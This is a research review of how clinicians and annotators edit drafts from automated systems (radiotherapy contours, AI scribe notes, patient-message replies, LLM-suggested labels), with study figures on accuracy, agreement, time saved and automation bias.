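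The eye-tracking review pooled 19 studies with 492 participants and found a correlation of 0.47 between post-editing and mental engagement. It included any study that linked a feature of post-editing to a measure of mental activity, whether or not anyone had translated the same text from scratch, so the correlation doesn't show that post-editing is harder than translating. The review's method also discarded the direction of the effects, so the 20 negative results out of 193 counted as positive. Removing those 20 lowered the correlation only to 0.43.

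The review also explains how a draft could make the work easier and the result worse. Reading a fluent translation prepares the editor to interpret the original in the same way, so the two seem to match. This saves effort when the draft is right, but makes the editor more likely to miss an error. A poor draft can add effort, because the editor has to set aside a misleading interpretation before finding a better one. Fatigue also builds up over a long session, so an editor might find each sentence easy and still check less carefully by the end of the day.

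## Oncologists editing tumour and organ outlines

Radiotherapy clinicians also edit complete drafts, in their case outlines on a scan. Before treatment, someone has to mark the tumour and nearby organs on each slice of the scan so that planners can aim a high dose at the tumour and limit the dose to the organs. This work, called contouring, is slow, and experienced oncologists often disagree about where a boundary lies. In many hospitals, software now draws the outlines first and a clinician edits them with brush and eraser tools. Older programs stretch outlines from previous patients to fit the new scan, while newer ones use neural networks trained on many scans.

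The target can be harder to outline than an organ because it often has no visible edge. Oncologists include surrounding tissue that may contain microscopic disease. Planners then add a margin, often 5 to 10 mm, to allow for movement and other errors.

Researchers usually measure how well two outlines match with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| and |B| are the volumes inside the two outlines, and |A∩B| is the volume inside both. Identical outlines score 1 and outlines that don't overlap score 0. For example, if one oncologist outlines 100 cm³, another outlines 80 cm³, and 72 cm³ lies inside both, the score is (2 × 72)/(100 + 80), or 0.80.

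The same error lowers the score more for a small structure than for a large one. An outline that lies 2 mm inside the true surface everywhere scores 0.90 for a sphere with a radius of 30 mm and 0.36 for one with a radius of 5 mm. The score also doesn't show where the outlines differ. Many studies therefore report the distance between the two boundaries as well, usually ignoring the largest 5% of gaps.

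### Agreement between clinicians

In *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, Darby, Kilgour and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 studies in which clinicians edited automatic outlines. Nearly all found that clinicians agreed more when they edited a draft than when they drew by hand. The gains were most consistent for organs with clear edges, such as the bladder, lungs and heart. The studies included between one and 55 patients and between two and 30 clinicians, and they used too many different measures for the reviewers to pool their results.

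The table below gives example scores, all comparing clinicians with one another. The bladder, rectum and prostate figures come from Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*. The brainstem and larynx figures come from another study in the review. The breast lymph node figures come from a conference abstract outside the review, Adriaans, Dankers and colleagues (2023), *Interobserver study of deep learning-based segmentation for nodal target volumes*.

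| Structure | Number of clinicians | Dice, drawn by hand | Dice, edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 2 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Rectum | 2 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Prostate | 2 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Brainstem | 4 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Larynx | 4 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Breast lymph nodes | 5 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Darby and colleagues single out the prostate bed, the area left after a surgeon removes the prostate, as a structure for which software helped little. Their table gives a score of 0.67 with software and 0.65 without, but the two scores measure different things. The original study, *Technology assessment of automated atlas based segmentation in prostate bed contouring* (Hwee, Louie and colleagues, 2011), got 0.67 by comparing the edited outlines with a consensus of five oncologists' manual outlines. The 0.65 is the agreement between the individual oncologists' manual outlines. The scores therefore don't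 show whether editing a shared draft made the oncologists agree more.

Compared with the consensus, the unedited drafts scored 0.48, the edited drafts 0.67 and the manual outlines 0.78. Editing clearly improved the poor drafts. The manual outlines had an advantage because the researchers had built the consensus from them, so their higher score is weaker evidence that drawing by hand was better than editing.

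The evidence on breast lymph nodes is mixed. Darby and colleagues describe a study of 30 oncologists in which software helped very little with these nodes. In the study by Adriaans and colleagues, however, the five oncologists agreed much more after editing. Both studies used only two patients. The results may depend on the software and patients as much as on the anatomy.

Higher agreement between oncologists doesn't show that their outlines are more accurate, because they all edited the same draft. The same problem arises when people label text from shared suggestions. To test accuracy, researchers have to compare the edited outlines with a reference made without the draft.

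### Accuracy against an expert reference

Arjmandi and colleagues made this comparison. Of the studies Darby and colleagues reviewed, they credit only this one with explicitly assessing automation bias. Two oncologists, each with more than ten years' experience, outlined the prostate and nearby organs of 15 patients by hand. Two months later, they edited outlines of the same scans drafted by a commercial program called Limbus. They did each task twice, at least two weeks apart, and the researchers disguised the repeated scans as new patients. Three experts then agreed on reference outlines, and the researchers added ten more patients for the comparison with these.

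| Structure | Unedited draft | Edited draft (each oncologist) | Drawn by hand (each oncologist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 0.74 | 0.81, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.83 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.81, 0.86 | 0.84, 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.93, 0.91 |

The two oncologists agreed more about the prostate when they edited the drafts than when they drew by hand, but their edited outlines were less accurate. Editing closed only about two-thirds of the accuracy gap between the drafts and their manual outlines. A hospital that already uses the drafts would therefore gain accuracy by having oncologists edit them, while one that draws the prostate by hand would lose a little by switching to edited drafts. For the bladder, where the draft was already good, the edited outlines were at least as accurate as the manual ones.

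The second oncologist's edits improved the prostate drafts' overall overlap with the reference but left or created larger boundary errors in some places. Ignoring the largest gaps, the unedited drafts were up to 9.7 mm from the reference, and the edited ones were up to 11.8 mm from it. The outlines this oncologist had drawn by hand were up to 5.4 mm from it.

Arjmandi and colleagues suggest automation bias as one explanation, but note that the oncologists may have knowingly accepted outlines that seemed good enough. An oncologist who leaves a 2 mm error after judging it harmless is using time sensibly, even though the Dice score falls. Anchoring is a third possibility. The study can't separate these explanations because nobody asked the oncologists why they had left a boundary alone. It also involved only two oncologists at one hospital.

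Other studies found that editing did not reduce accuracy. In *Evaluation of deep learning-based autosegmentation in breast cancer radiotherapy*, 11 experts outlined nine organs in ten patients, and an independent committee chose the best manual outline as the reference. Manual outlines scored 0.88 on average. AI drafts scored 0.90 both before and after editing, although the edits introduced slight differences between experts.

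*Reducing inter-observer variability and interaction time of MR liver volumetry* (Chlebus, Meine and colleagues, 2019) found small improvements from editing. The study compared outlines of 21 patients' livers with more precise reference outlines, prepared to the standard for planning surgery. The AI draft's volume was wrong by 4.5% on average, and two people who corrected it reduced the error to 3.5% and 3.1%. Three others who drew the liver by hand had errors of 3.6% to 5.8%. The person with the best corrected outlines had also helped make the reference outlines, so that result may be too favourable.

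People can also agree on a wrong answer when they work without a draft. For one of these patients, all three people who outlined the liver by hand left out a large lesion, and their volumes were 22% to 23% off. The software's draft was about 11% off, and the two people who corrected it reduced the error to 1.6% and 0.1%.

In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool for male pelvis*, oncologists said whether they would accept manual and edited outlines of the same 96 structures. They accepted only the edited outline in eight cases and only the manual one in four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is some evidence that the edited outlines weren't obviously worse than the manual ones. But a reviewer may accept an outline that is several millimetres out, so the test could miss the kind of error that Arjmandi and colleagues measured.

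### How much of a draft's error remains

A more direct test of the draft's influence gives the same clinicians better and worse drafts of the same structure. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, with 13 physicians and scans of patients with bladder cancer. In adaptive radiotherapy, clinicians update the outlines at each session because the bladder changes shape from day to day. Software carries the target outline over from an earlier scan, and a physician corrects it by comparing the two scans side by side.

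The researchers chose 13 short stretches of boundary where two programs' drafts differed by more than 5 mm. Each stretch lay near a fixed landmark, such as a bone, so the researchers could determine the correct boundary without relying on anyone's edited outline. The physicians corrected both drafts in separate sessions, without knowing which program had produced each.

In 151 of 169 comparisons, the draft that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards. Physicians made bigger changes to the worse draft in 119 of the comparisons, but usually not big enough to make up the difference. On average, about 70% of a draft's error remained, so a boundary that started 10 mm out would end up about 7 mm out. The best physician left 43%, and one removed none on average. Physicians with more than two years' contouring experience removed about 12 to 13 percentage points more of the error than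 those with less.

This explains how agreement can rise without much gain in accuracy. If several physicians start from a draft that is 10 mm out and each removes 3 mm, their outlines will match almost perfectly but all be 7 mm out. Averaging their outlines reduces noise but doesn't remove the error they all took from the draft. When Guberina and colleagues merged all 13 physicians' corrections into a consensus outline, about 62% of the original error remained.

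The researchers chose places with large disagreements, so the size of these errors isn't typical. The drafts also influenced the rest of the boundary, where the two versions typically differed by less than 2 mm and about three-quarters of that difference remained after correction. No physicians drew the target from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done better without a draft.

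### Time saved by editing

Editing is usually much faster than drawing by hand. Costin, Marcu and Marcu (2026), in *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk*, timed the outlining of ten organs in 50 patients with head and neck cancer. Manual outlining took 21.2 minutes, and software followed by editing took 9.25 minutes. The physicist who edited the software's drafts compared them with finished manual outlines, which are not available in ordinary work, so times there may differ.

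Another head and neck study, *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring*, reports a median of 55 minutes for contouring by hand and 17 minutes for reviewing and editing AI drafts. The saving was 28 minutes, or about half, once the researchers included the time to process and import the drafts. The saving is smaller when drafts need more work. For the prostate bed and nearby organs, Hwee and colleagues recorded 17.5 minutes by hand and 14.1 minutes with editing, and the oncologists considered only 12% of the unedited drafts acceptable.

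A large time saving can also mean that reviewers are leaving errors uncorrected. *Clinical Use of a Commercial Artificial Intelligence-Based Software for Autocontouring* (Hoque, Pirrone and colleagues, 2023) found that editing drafts cut contouring time by 84% for head and neck cancer. But for the brachial plexus, the bundle of nerves that runs to the arm, the drafts barely overlapped with the manual outlines, with Dice scores of 0.11 to 0.13. The edited versions scored 0.92 to 0.93 against the drafts, so the oncologists had hardly changed them. With so little overlap between the drafts and the manual outlines, one or both must have been badly wrong.

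Faster contouring lets hospitals outline organs they would otherwise skip. In the study by Costin and colleagues, the software also drew 29 organs that the hospital didn't normally outline. Based on these drafts, the muscle used in swallowing appeared to have received more than the recommended dose in 56% of patients. Nobody had edited these outlines, and some of the excess dose was hard to avoid because the tumour target included part of the muscle in half of the patients. But without the drafts, the planners would have had no figure for the dose to this muscle.

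### When an edit changes the dose

How much an outline error affects treatment depends on where the error is. The review *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* explains that a small error can matter a great deal where the dose changes steeply, as at the edge of a target, while a larger error in an area with a uniformly low dose may make no practical difference.

A short edit in the right place can therefore be well worth the time. In *A combined automatic organ at risk contouring and synthetic Computed Tomography solution*, editing the bowel outline took about 3.5 minutes per patient in one group. The highest bowel dose calculated from the draft outline differed from the manual figure by an average of 14.6 gray (the unit of radiation dose). Editing reduced the difference to 5.1 gray. For comparison, head and neck patients in the study by Costin and colleagues typically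 received about 2 gray per session.

Other edits have no clinical consequence. *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* notes that junior doctors need about ten minutes to edit automatic outlines of the pelvic organs. But the researchers found no difference in target coverage or organ dose between treatments planned from edited and unedited organ outlines. Hoque and colleagues likewise found few significant differences between plans based on edited drafts and those based on manual outlines. The exceptions were the anal canal and the brachial plexus, and the oncologists had left the poor drafts of the plexus almost unchanged.

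Some dose comparisons, however, can't detect a serious outlining error. Arjmandi and colleagues made a new treatment plan for each set of prostate outlines and judged each plan by the dose to its own outline. Every plan met the hospital's requirements. But if an outline leaves out part of the prostate, a plan can cover the outline fully and still give the missing part too little radiation.

The same problem affected their other test, which calculated the dose inside the oncologists' outlines using plans made for the expert reference. The edited outlines were less accurate than the manual ones but received better coverage. They tended to be too small in the middle of the prostate, so more of their area fell within the high-dose region. The manual outlines were too large there and extended beyond that region.

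Guberina and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the dose to tissue that belonged in the target but lay outside the outline. They counted a missed area as underdosed if it received the equivalent of less than 95% of the intended dose. With a 3 mm safety margin, 38% of the missed areas were underdosed before the physicians' corrections and 23% afterwards. Widening the margin to 7 mm reduced the share to 8%, but a wider margin also exposes more healthy tissue to radiation.

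The missed areas were small, typically 1.4% of the target, though even a small underdosed area can let a tumour survive. The effects of software errors partly average out over a course of treatment if the errors fall in different places from one session to the next, but if the software makes the same error every day and physicians correct only part of it, the same tissue receives too little radiation each time.

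## Doctors editing AI-drafted messages and notes

Language models now draft much of the text that doctors used to write. When a patient sends a message through a hospital's online portal, a model can draft the reply, which the doctor edits or ignores. AI scribe software records and transcribes a consultation, then drafts the visit note. Other tools condense a patient's records into a discharge summary or draft a radiology report from a scan. A doctor editing a visit note has to compare it with a conversation that is already over, whereas an oncologist editing an outline can compare it with the scan on the screen.

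Most of these drafts are good, but a few contain dangerous errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 doctors in California assessed 356 AI-drafted notes of their own consultations. They found that 18% of the notes left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained something nobody had said, and 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of drafted replies to hypothetical cancer patients, in which about 7% of the replies posed a risk of severe harm or death.

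### A simulation with four faulty drafts

In a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch such errors. They asked 20 primary care doctors to edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the serious errors in four of the drafts. One had a mistake in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third did not treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with classic signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

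In a simulation reported in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts on average. At least 13 doctors missed each of the four errors, and only one doctor corrected them all. Review would therefore have reduced the share of faulty replies from 22% to about 15%, if the doctors spoiled none of the good ones. Because all the doctors worked from drafts, the simulation doesn't show how many would have made the same mistakes unaided.

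Doctors who edit a draft don't necessarily check it for errors. Between 35% and 45% of the 20 doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four doctors must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the doctors nevertheless called the drafts helpful, 80% said they reduced mental workload, and 75% believed they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts may have made the doctors complacent. Doctors replying to their own patients might catch more errors because they know the patients, or fewer because they are busier.

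### Omissions and false statements

In *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that omissions can be especially hard to catch. A doctor can question a false statement while reading the draft, but to catch an omission, the doctor has to work out what a complete answer would contain and then notice that part of it is missing. A fluent draft makes this harder because it already looks finished. For example, general advice about stomach viruses can be correct and still be the wrong reply to a child who needs urgent treatment for diabetes. Only five of the 20 doctors in the simulation caught that error.

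The argument that doctors miss omissions more often than factual errors is stronger than the evidence for it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of automatic checkers, points out that the doctors in the simulation caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each. But the simulation had only four faulty drafts, too few to detect a modest difference. The same paper cites a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside the text found 50.4% of omissions, but the tasks were too different to attribute the higher rate to the source document.

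Omissions seem to be more common than invented content but less often serious. In the notes that Taylor and colleagues studied, doctors rated 7 of 64 omissions as potentially serious, compared with 9 of 41 inventions, though they could rate only the omissions they noticed. O'Kane and colleagues cite research with a similar pattern, in which 16.7% of omissions and 44% of invented sentences could have caused major harm.

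### Cases where review removed errors

O'Kane and colleagues also write that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. They mention this while discussing how clinicians edit AI drafts, but doctors were responsible for only a small part of the fall. The figures come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, who studied 217 notes that doctors had dictated in 2016. Professional transcriptionists corrected the software's text first, and the doctors then reviewed and signed it. The percentages are the shares of notes with at least one clinically significant error:

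| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of these errors by 91%, and the doctors then removed about half of the rest. Zhou and colleagues counted an error when the text differed from the recording, and called it clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note. In one case, the software replaced Rapamune, a transplant drug, with verapamil, a heart drug. The researchers did not count mistakes the doctors made while dictating.

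Several conditions favoured correction here. The transcriptionists could compare the text with a recording, and checking it was their job. The raw notes also averaged almost 38 errors of all kinds, so the transcriptionists were likely to fix far more errors than they introduced.

The doctors reviewed the text less thoroughly. The transcriptionists had marked words they couldn't make out so that the doctors could fill them in, but 16 of the signed notes still contained these marks. In another note, the software dropped "as needed" from an instruction for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it. After both reviews, the number of missing-word errors was 4.7% of the number in the raw text, compared with 3.7% for added words. This fits the idea that omissions are harder to catch, but the difference is small.

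Doctors did better at catching an invented procedure in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025). Six emergency doctors in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed this, and the least experienced left it in. They had written up the same case shortly before, which probably made the error easier to spot. It was also only one error, so it is weak evidence of how often doctors catch inventions in general.

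Song and colleagues also found omissions in six of the drafts. The doctors had left out the same information in 21 of their 36 handwritten notes on those cases, so it may not have been important. The researchers did not report whether the doctors added the missing information when they edited the drafts.

Three other emergency doctors scored all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been produced:

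| Version | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 4.03 | 4.20 | 4.11 | 3.85 |
| Unedited AI draft | 4.34 | 4.45 | 3.98 | 4.16 |
| Edited AI draft | 4.23 | 4.38 | 4.23 | 4.17 |

The edited drafts were better than the notes doctors wrote themselves on every measure. Compared with the unedited drafts, they were more concise but slightly less complete and correct. But the raters saw each unedited draft six times, and when the researchers counted only the first viewing, the only remaining difference was that the edited drafts were more concise. Editing a draft took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 69.5 seconds for writing a note, though the doctors' familiarity with the cases probably explains some of the difference.

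In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had three readers, one qualified radiologist and two trainees, report on 20 chest CT scans. For half of the scans, each reader edited a standard template that described a normal chest. For the other half, they edited a draft that GPT-4 had written from the original report. The researchers had put one to three errors into half of the drafts.

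The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft, although one of the three readers saved very little. The finished reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with the draft and 0.38 with the template, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drafts did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but 59 reports in total may have been too few to detect a real effect. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

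AI drafts of simpler reports may already leave radiologists little to correct. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists judged 97.4% of the sentences in AI-written reports to be error-free, compared with 97.7% in reports by radiologists. If an editor fixed half of the faulty sentences in such drafts but introduced errors into one in 75 of the correct ones, the drafts would have as many faulty sentences as before.

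### What the amount of editing shows

Hospitals can easily measure how much doctors change a draft, but this may not reliably show how good the draft was. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) measured how much residents (doctors in specialist training) changed summaries of 100 hospital stays. For each stay, a resident spent ten minutes reading the patient's records. The resident then had three minutes to improve each of two summaries, one written by the patient's own doctors and one by GPT-4, without knowing which was which.

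The researchers measured edit distance in characters and divided it by the length of the original or edited version, whichever was longer. By this measure, the residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI summaries and 44.8% in the human ones. Small and colleagues concluded that the AI summaries were of higher quality. But part of the gap comes from length, since the AI summaries averaged 282 words and the human ones 226. The residents also changed fewer characters in total in the AI summaries, though that difference was not statistically significant.

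Senior doctors then compared the edited versions and found the AI summaries more complete, which supports the researchers' conclusion. But they also found more false content in the AI summaries, judging the human summary freer of it in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI summary in 19. Most of the differences were slight, and the senior doctors attributed many to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. Still, the residents had changed less of the AI summaries and left more errors in them.

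As with translators, a low edit rate can result from either a good draft or careless reading. The rate also doesn't reflect how much each change matters. In one of the notes that Zhou and colleagues studied, the software had inserted "no" into a sentence about a blocked bile duct. Deleting the word and a space from a 1,500-character note would change 0.2% of the text but reverse the finding. Rewriting a clumsy paragraph could change 20% without affecting the patient's care.

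Doctors also edit for reasons other than errors. Among the California doctors, the median note had 9% of its words changed, and 14.9% of notes had no edits. Doctors' individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The ear, nose and throat specialists reported no errors in the 26 notes they assessed, but in the 21 notes with editing data, they changed a median of 34.4% of the words. Only three of these specialists took part, so the heavy editing may reflect their personal habits.

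*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined doctors' edits to 200 notes. Most concerned clinical facts rather than style. About 40% of the edited passages involved tests, procedures or orders for them, 27% involved medication, and only 7% involved tone or how certain the doctor sounded. In one medication edit, a doctor changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. These edits seem more useful than many of the translators' rewordings, but the researchers compared the drafts with the final notes, not with the consultations, so they could not tell whether each change was right or which errors the doctors had missed.

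Doctors sometimes edit a correct draft to add information the AI didn't have. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors often adapted generic answers to local practices and to their patients' expectations. A heavily edited reply may therefore have started as a sound draft that lacked local details.

Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of notes that doctors edit heavily and the share they don't edit at all, because a change could reveal that doctors have become less vigilant. But fewer edits could also mean that the software has improved, so a hospital would still need to check accuracy separately.

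### The Dartmouth analysis of patient messages

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a Dartmouth College study by Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, predicted how much clinicians would have to change AI-drafted replies. It compared the drafts with replies that clinicians had written separately, using a language model to identify matching content. Reporting on the study in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock wrote that AI drafts often create more editing work than they save, but the study did not measure this, because no doctor in it edited a draft.

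The study used about 144,000 of its 146,000 patient conversations as training data, though news coverage emphasised the full number. The researchers evaluated drafts for three sets of messages, 700 in total, but tested the commercial models on only 100 of these, which were partly synthetic to protect patients' privacy.

Their main score works like the Dice coefficient for outlines. Suppose a clinician's reply has five sentences and the AI's draft has ten, two of which match the clinician's. The score is (2 × 2)/(5 + 10), or 0.27. To turn the draft into the reply, the clinician would delete eight sentences and write three, making 11 changes. If nothing had matched, the clinician would have made 15, so the two matches save 27% of the changes.

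The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26, and a small model the researchers trained for the task scored 0.25. Seegmiller and colleagues infer that such drafts would reduce editing by 25–26%. This saving is relative to editing a useless draft, not to writing the reply from scratch. In the example, a clinician who ignored the draft would write only five sentences, while one who used it would read ten, delete eight and write three. Nobody measured how long each step takes, so it is unclear which is quicker.

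The prediction also assumes that clinicians would keep editing until the draft had the same content as their own reply, but they may accept a different reply that is good enough. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was only 0.24. Clinicians differ widely in what they would write, so a low score doesn't mean that a draft is bad.

The researchers also compared the content of the replies, which gives clearer evidence of a weakness in the drafts. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but only 2% of drafts from three small models without special instructions included such questions. The drafts proposed tests or treatment 82% of the time, compared with 19% for clinicians' replies. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman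 with persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, whereas her doctor asked whether she might be pregnant. An editor who checked only whether the dietary advice was sound would miss this omission. Training the models on the kinds of content clinicians value raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 29%.

Timothy Burdick, one of the Dartmouth researchers, told Today's Hospitalist that changing 75% of a message might take longer than writing it from scratch (*Writing patient messages with AI*). This is a plausible opinion, but the study did not measure it. The same article says that the improved drafts could save doctors an hour or two a day, which the study did not measure either.

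Hospitals that use AI-drafted replies have measured doctors' time directly, with mixed results. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading messages, took about as long to reply, and sent longer replies. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a study at New York University in which the drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, although reviewing and editing them might offset the savings.

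Doctors also ignore most drafts. In the early hospital trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors and other staff used 12% to 36% of drafts, and in one trial they sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. Biro and colleagues asked doctors in their simulation to work from every draft, so their results may overstate how often faulty drafts reach patients. The hospital trials used GPT-4, and doctors may use more drafts as models improve. In another of these trials, doctors and other staff reported a lower workload and less exhaustion, even though they spent as long on messages as before.

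## Annotators reviewing labels suggested by a language model

Annotators read texts and sort them into categories, for example marking which online comments are abusive or which interviews mention money worries. Companies use these labels to train models and to check models' answers. Social scientists count the labels to find out how often people raise a topic. Labelling is slow and repetitive, so some projects now have a language model suggest labels for people to review. If annotators regularly accept the same wrong label, the mistake can affect every model or finding that relies on their work.

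### How researchers score labels

Several annotators often label the same text, and the project keeps the majority's answer. With five annotators, a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same label, so majority labels don't show how much the annotators disagreed.

To test a model, researchers often treat the majority labels as an answer key and calculate an F1 score. This is the Dice coefficient used for outlines, with labelled texts in place of volumes:

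F1 = 2 × matches / (labels from the model + labels in the key)

Suppose the key lists 10 interviews that mention money worries. The model marks 12, and six of these are in the key. Its F1 score is 12/22, or 0.55, where 1 is a perfect score.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far annotators agree with one another, allowing for agreement by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

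An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a tenth of all labels are "yes", two labels picked at random differ 18% of the time. Annotators who disagree on 9% of texts have an alpha of about 0.5, even though they agree on 91%. If half the labels were "yes", the same 91% agreement would give an alpha of about 0.82. Like other measures of inter-rater agreement, alpha doesn't measure whether the annotators are right.

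### An experiment with 410 annotators

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested what happens when online workers see a model's suggestions. They preregistered their hypotheses and collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 workers. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Community workers had already listed 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines and the influence of family and friends. A quote could have several themes or none.

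Five workers labelled each quote in each of four conditions, and each worker took part in only one:

- **No suggestions.** Workers saw only the quote and the list of themes.
- **Suggested tags.** GPT-4's labels appeared as text after the quote.
- **Suggested tags from AI.** Workers saw the same text and knew that the labels came from AI.
- **Pre-filled labels.** The form already had GPT-4's choices highlighted.

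The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the workers also chose:

| Workers choosing the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The pre-filled form produced the highest unanimous figure, 38%. Workers accepted most of the labels even when told that they came from AI. When Llama 3.1 made the suggestions instead, the majority chose 65% of its labels.

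Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent an average of 66 to 79 seconds on each quote, compared with 54 seconds for workers who didn't. The groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were for each quote, which may explain the extra time.

Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. But they did about as well as workers without suggestions on test questions whose answers nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed on. They evidently kept reading the quotes, which fits anchoring better than automation bias. However, the test questions were easy, so some workers may have checked the harder quotes less carefully.

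### Inflated scores and changed counts

GPT-4's average F1 score across the 20 themes was 0.47 when measured against the labels of workers who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as text. The difference came from the workers' labels, since GPT-4's were the same in both cases. Llama's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79.

In the money worries example, the model marked six interviews that were not in the key. If annotators accept four of these suggestions, the key grows from 10 interviews to 14 and the matches rise from six to 10. The F1 score rises from 0.55 to 0.77, although the model has not improved. A company that tested a model this way could conclude that it was ready to replace annotators, when the annotators had mostly been agreeing with its suggestions.

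Taking the suggestions from a different model may not solve the problem. GPT-4's labels matched Llama's better than they matched the unassisted workers', with an F1 score of 0.62. An answer key influenced by one of these models would therefore probably inflate the other's score.

The suggestions also changed how common some themes appeared to be. Without suggestions, the majority found only four quotes in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, but with GPT-4's suggestions shown as text, they found 19. This reason had been a quarter as common as wanting to get back to normal, and now the two were equally common. A health department might put more statistics in its leaflets because of the second count but not the first.

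The experiment doesn't show which count is closer to the truth. GPT-4 may have applied the theme too broadly, or the unassisted workers may have overlooked some quotes that fitted it. Either way, a researcher who reported only the second count would be presenting GPT-4's interpretation of the theme as the judgment of five people.

### Is disagreement an error?

Many projects treat disagreement between annotators as error that a majority vote can remove. This is most justified when the task has a definite answer, such as finding the number of patients in a published study. If five annotators each have an 80% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time.

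Showing annotators the same suggestion undermines majority voting because their mistakes are no longer independent. Suppose the model suggests a wrong label and each of five annotators has a 60% chance of accepting it. A majority will then accept it 68% of the time, so adding reviewers makes this error more likely to remain. Clinicians who edit the same faulty outline can likewise agree more without being more accurate.

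Other researchers argue that annotators often disagree because the text can be interpreted in more than one way, and that a single label erases those differences. Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, give the example of children who "started going to school". Here "school" can mean a place the children travel to or an activity they have begun, and neither reading is a mistake. The argument is strongest when the labels are meant to record how people react. If 40% of readers find a comment hateful, the majority label is "not hateful", and a model trained on it learns nothing about the 40%. Projects of this kind should keep every annotator's answer. Even a reasonable suggestion from a model can do harm here, because it leads annotators to give one answer where they would otherwise have given several reasonable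 ones.

Annotators also disagree because their instructions are unclear, and better instructions can fix this. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) themselves labelled texts from 14 political science studies and had 13 language models label them with the same instructions. The models disagreed with people mostly on the texts where people disagreed with each other. In the seven studies where the three researchers agreed most, the models matched one researcher's label on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed, and on 66% when they didn't.

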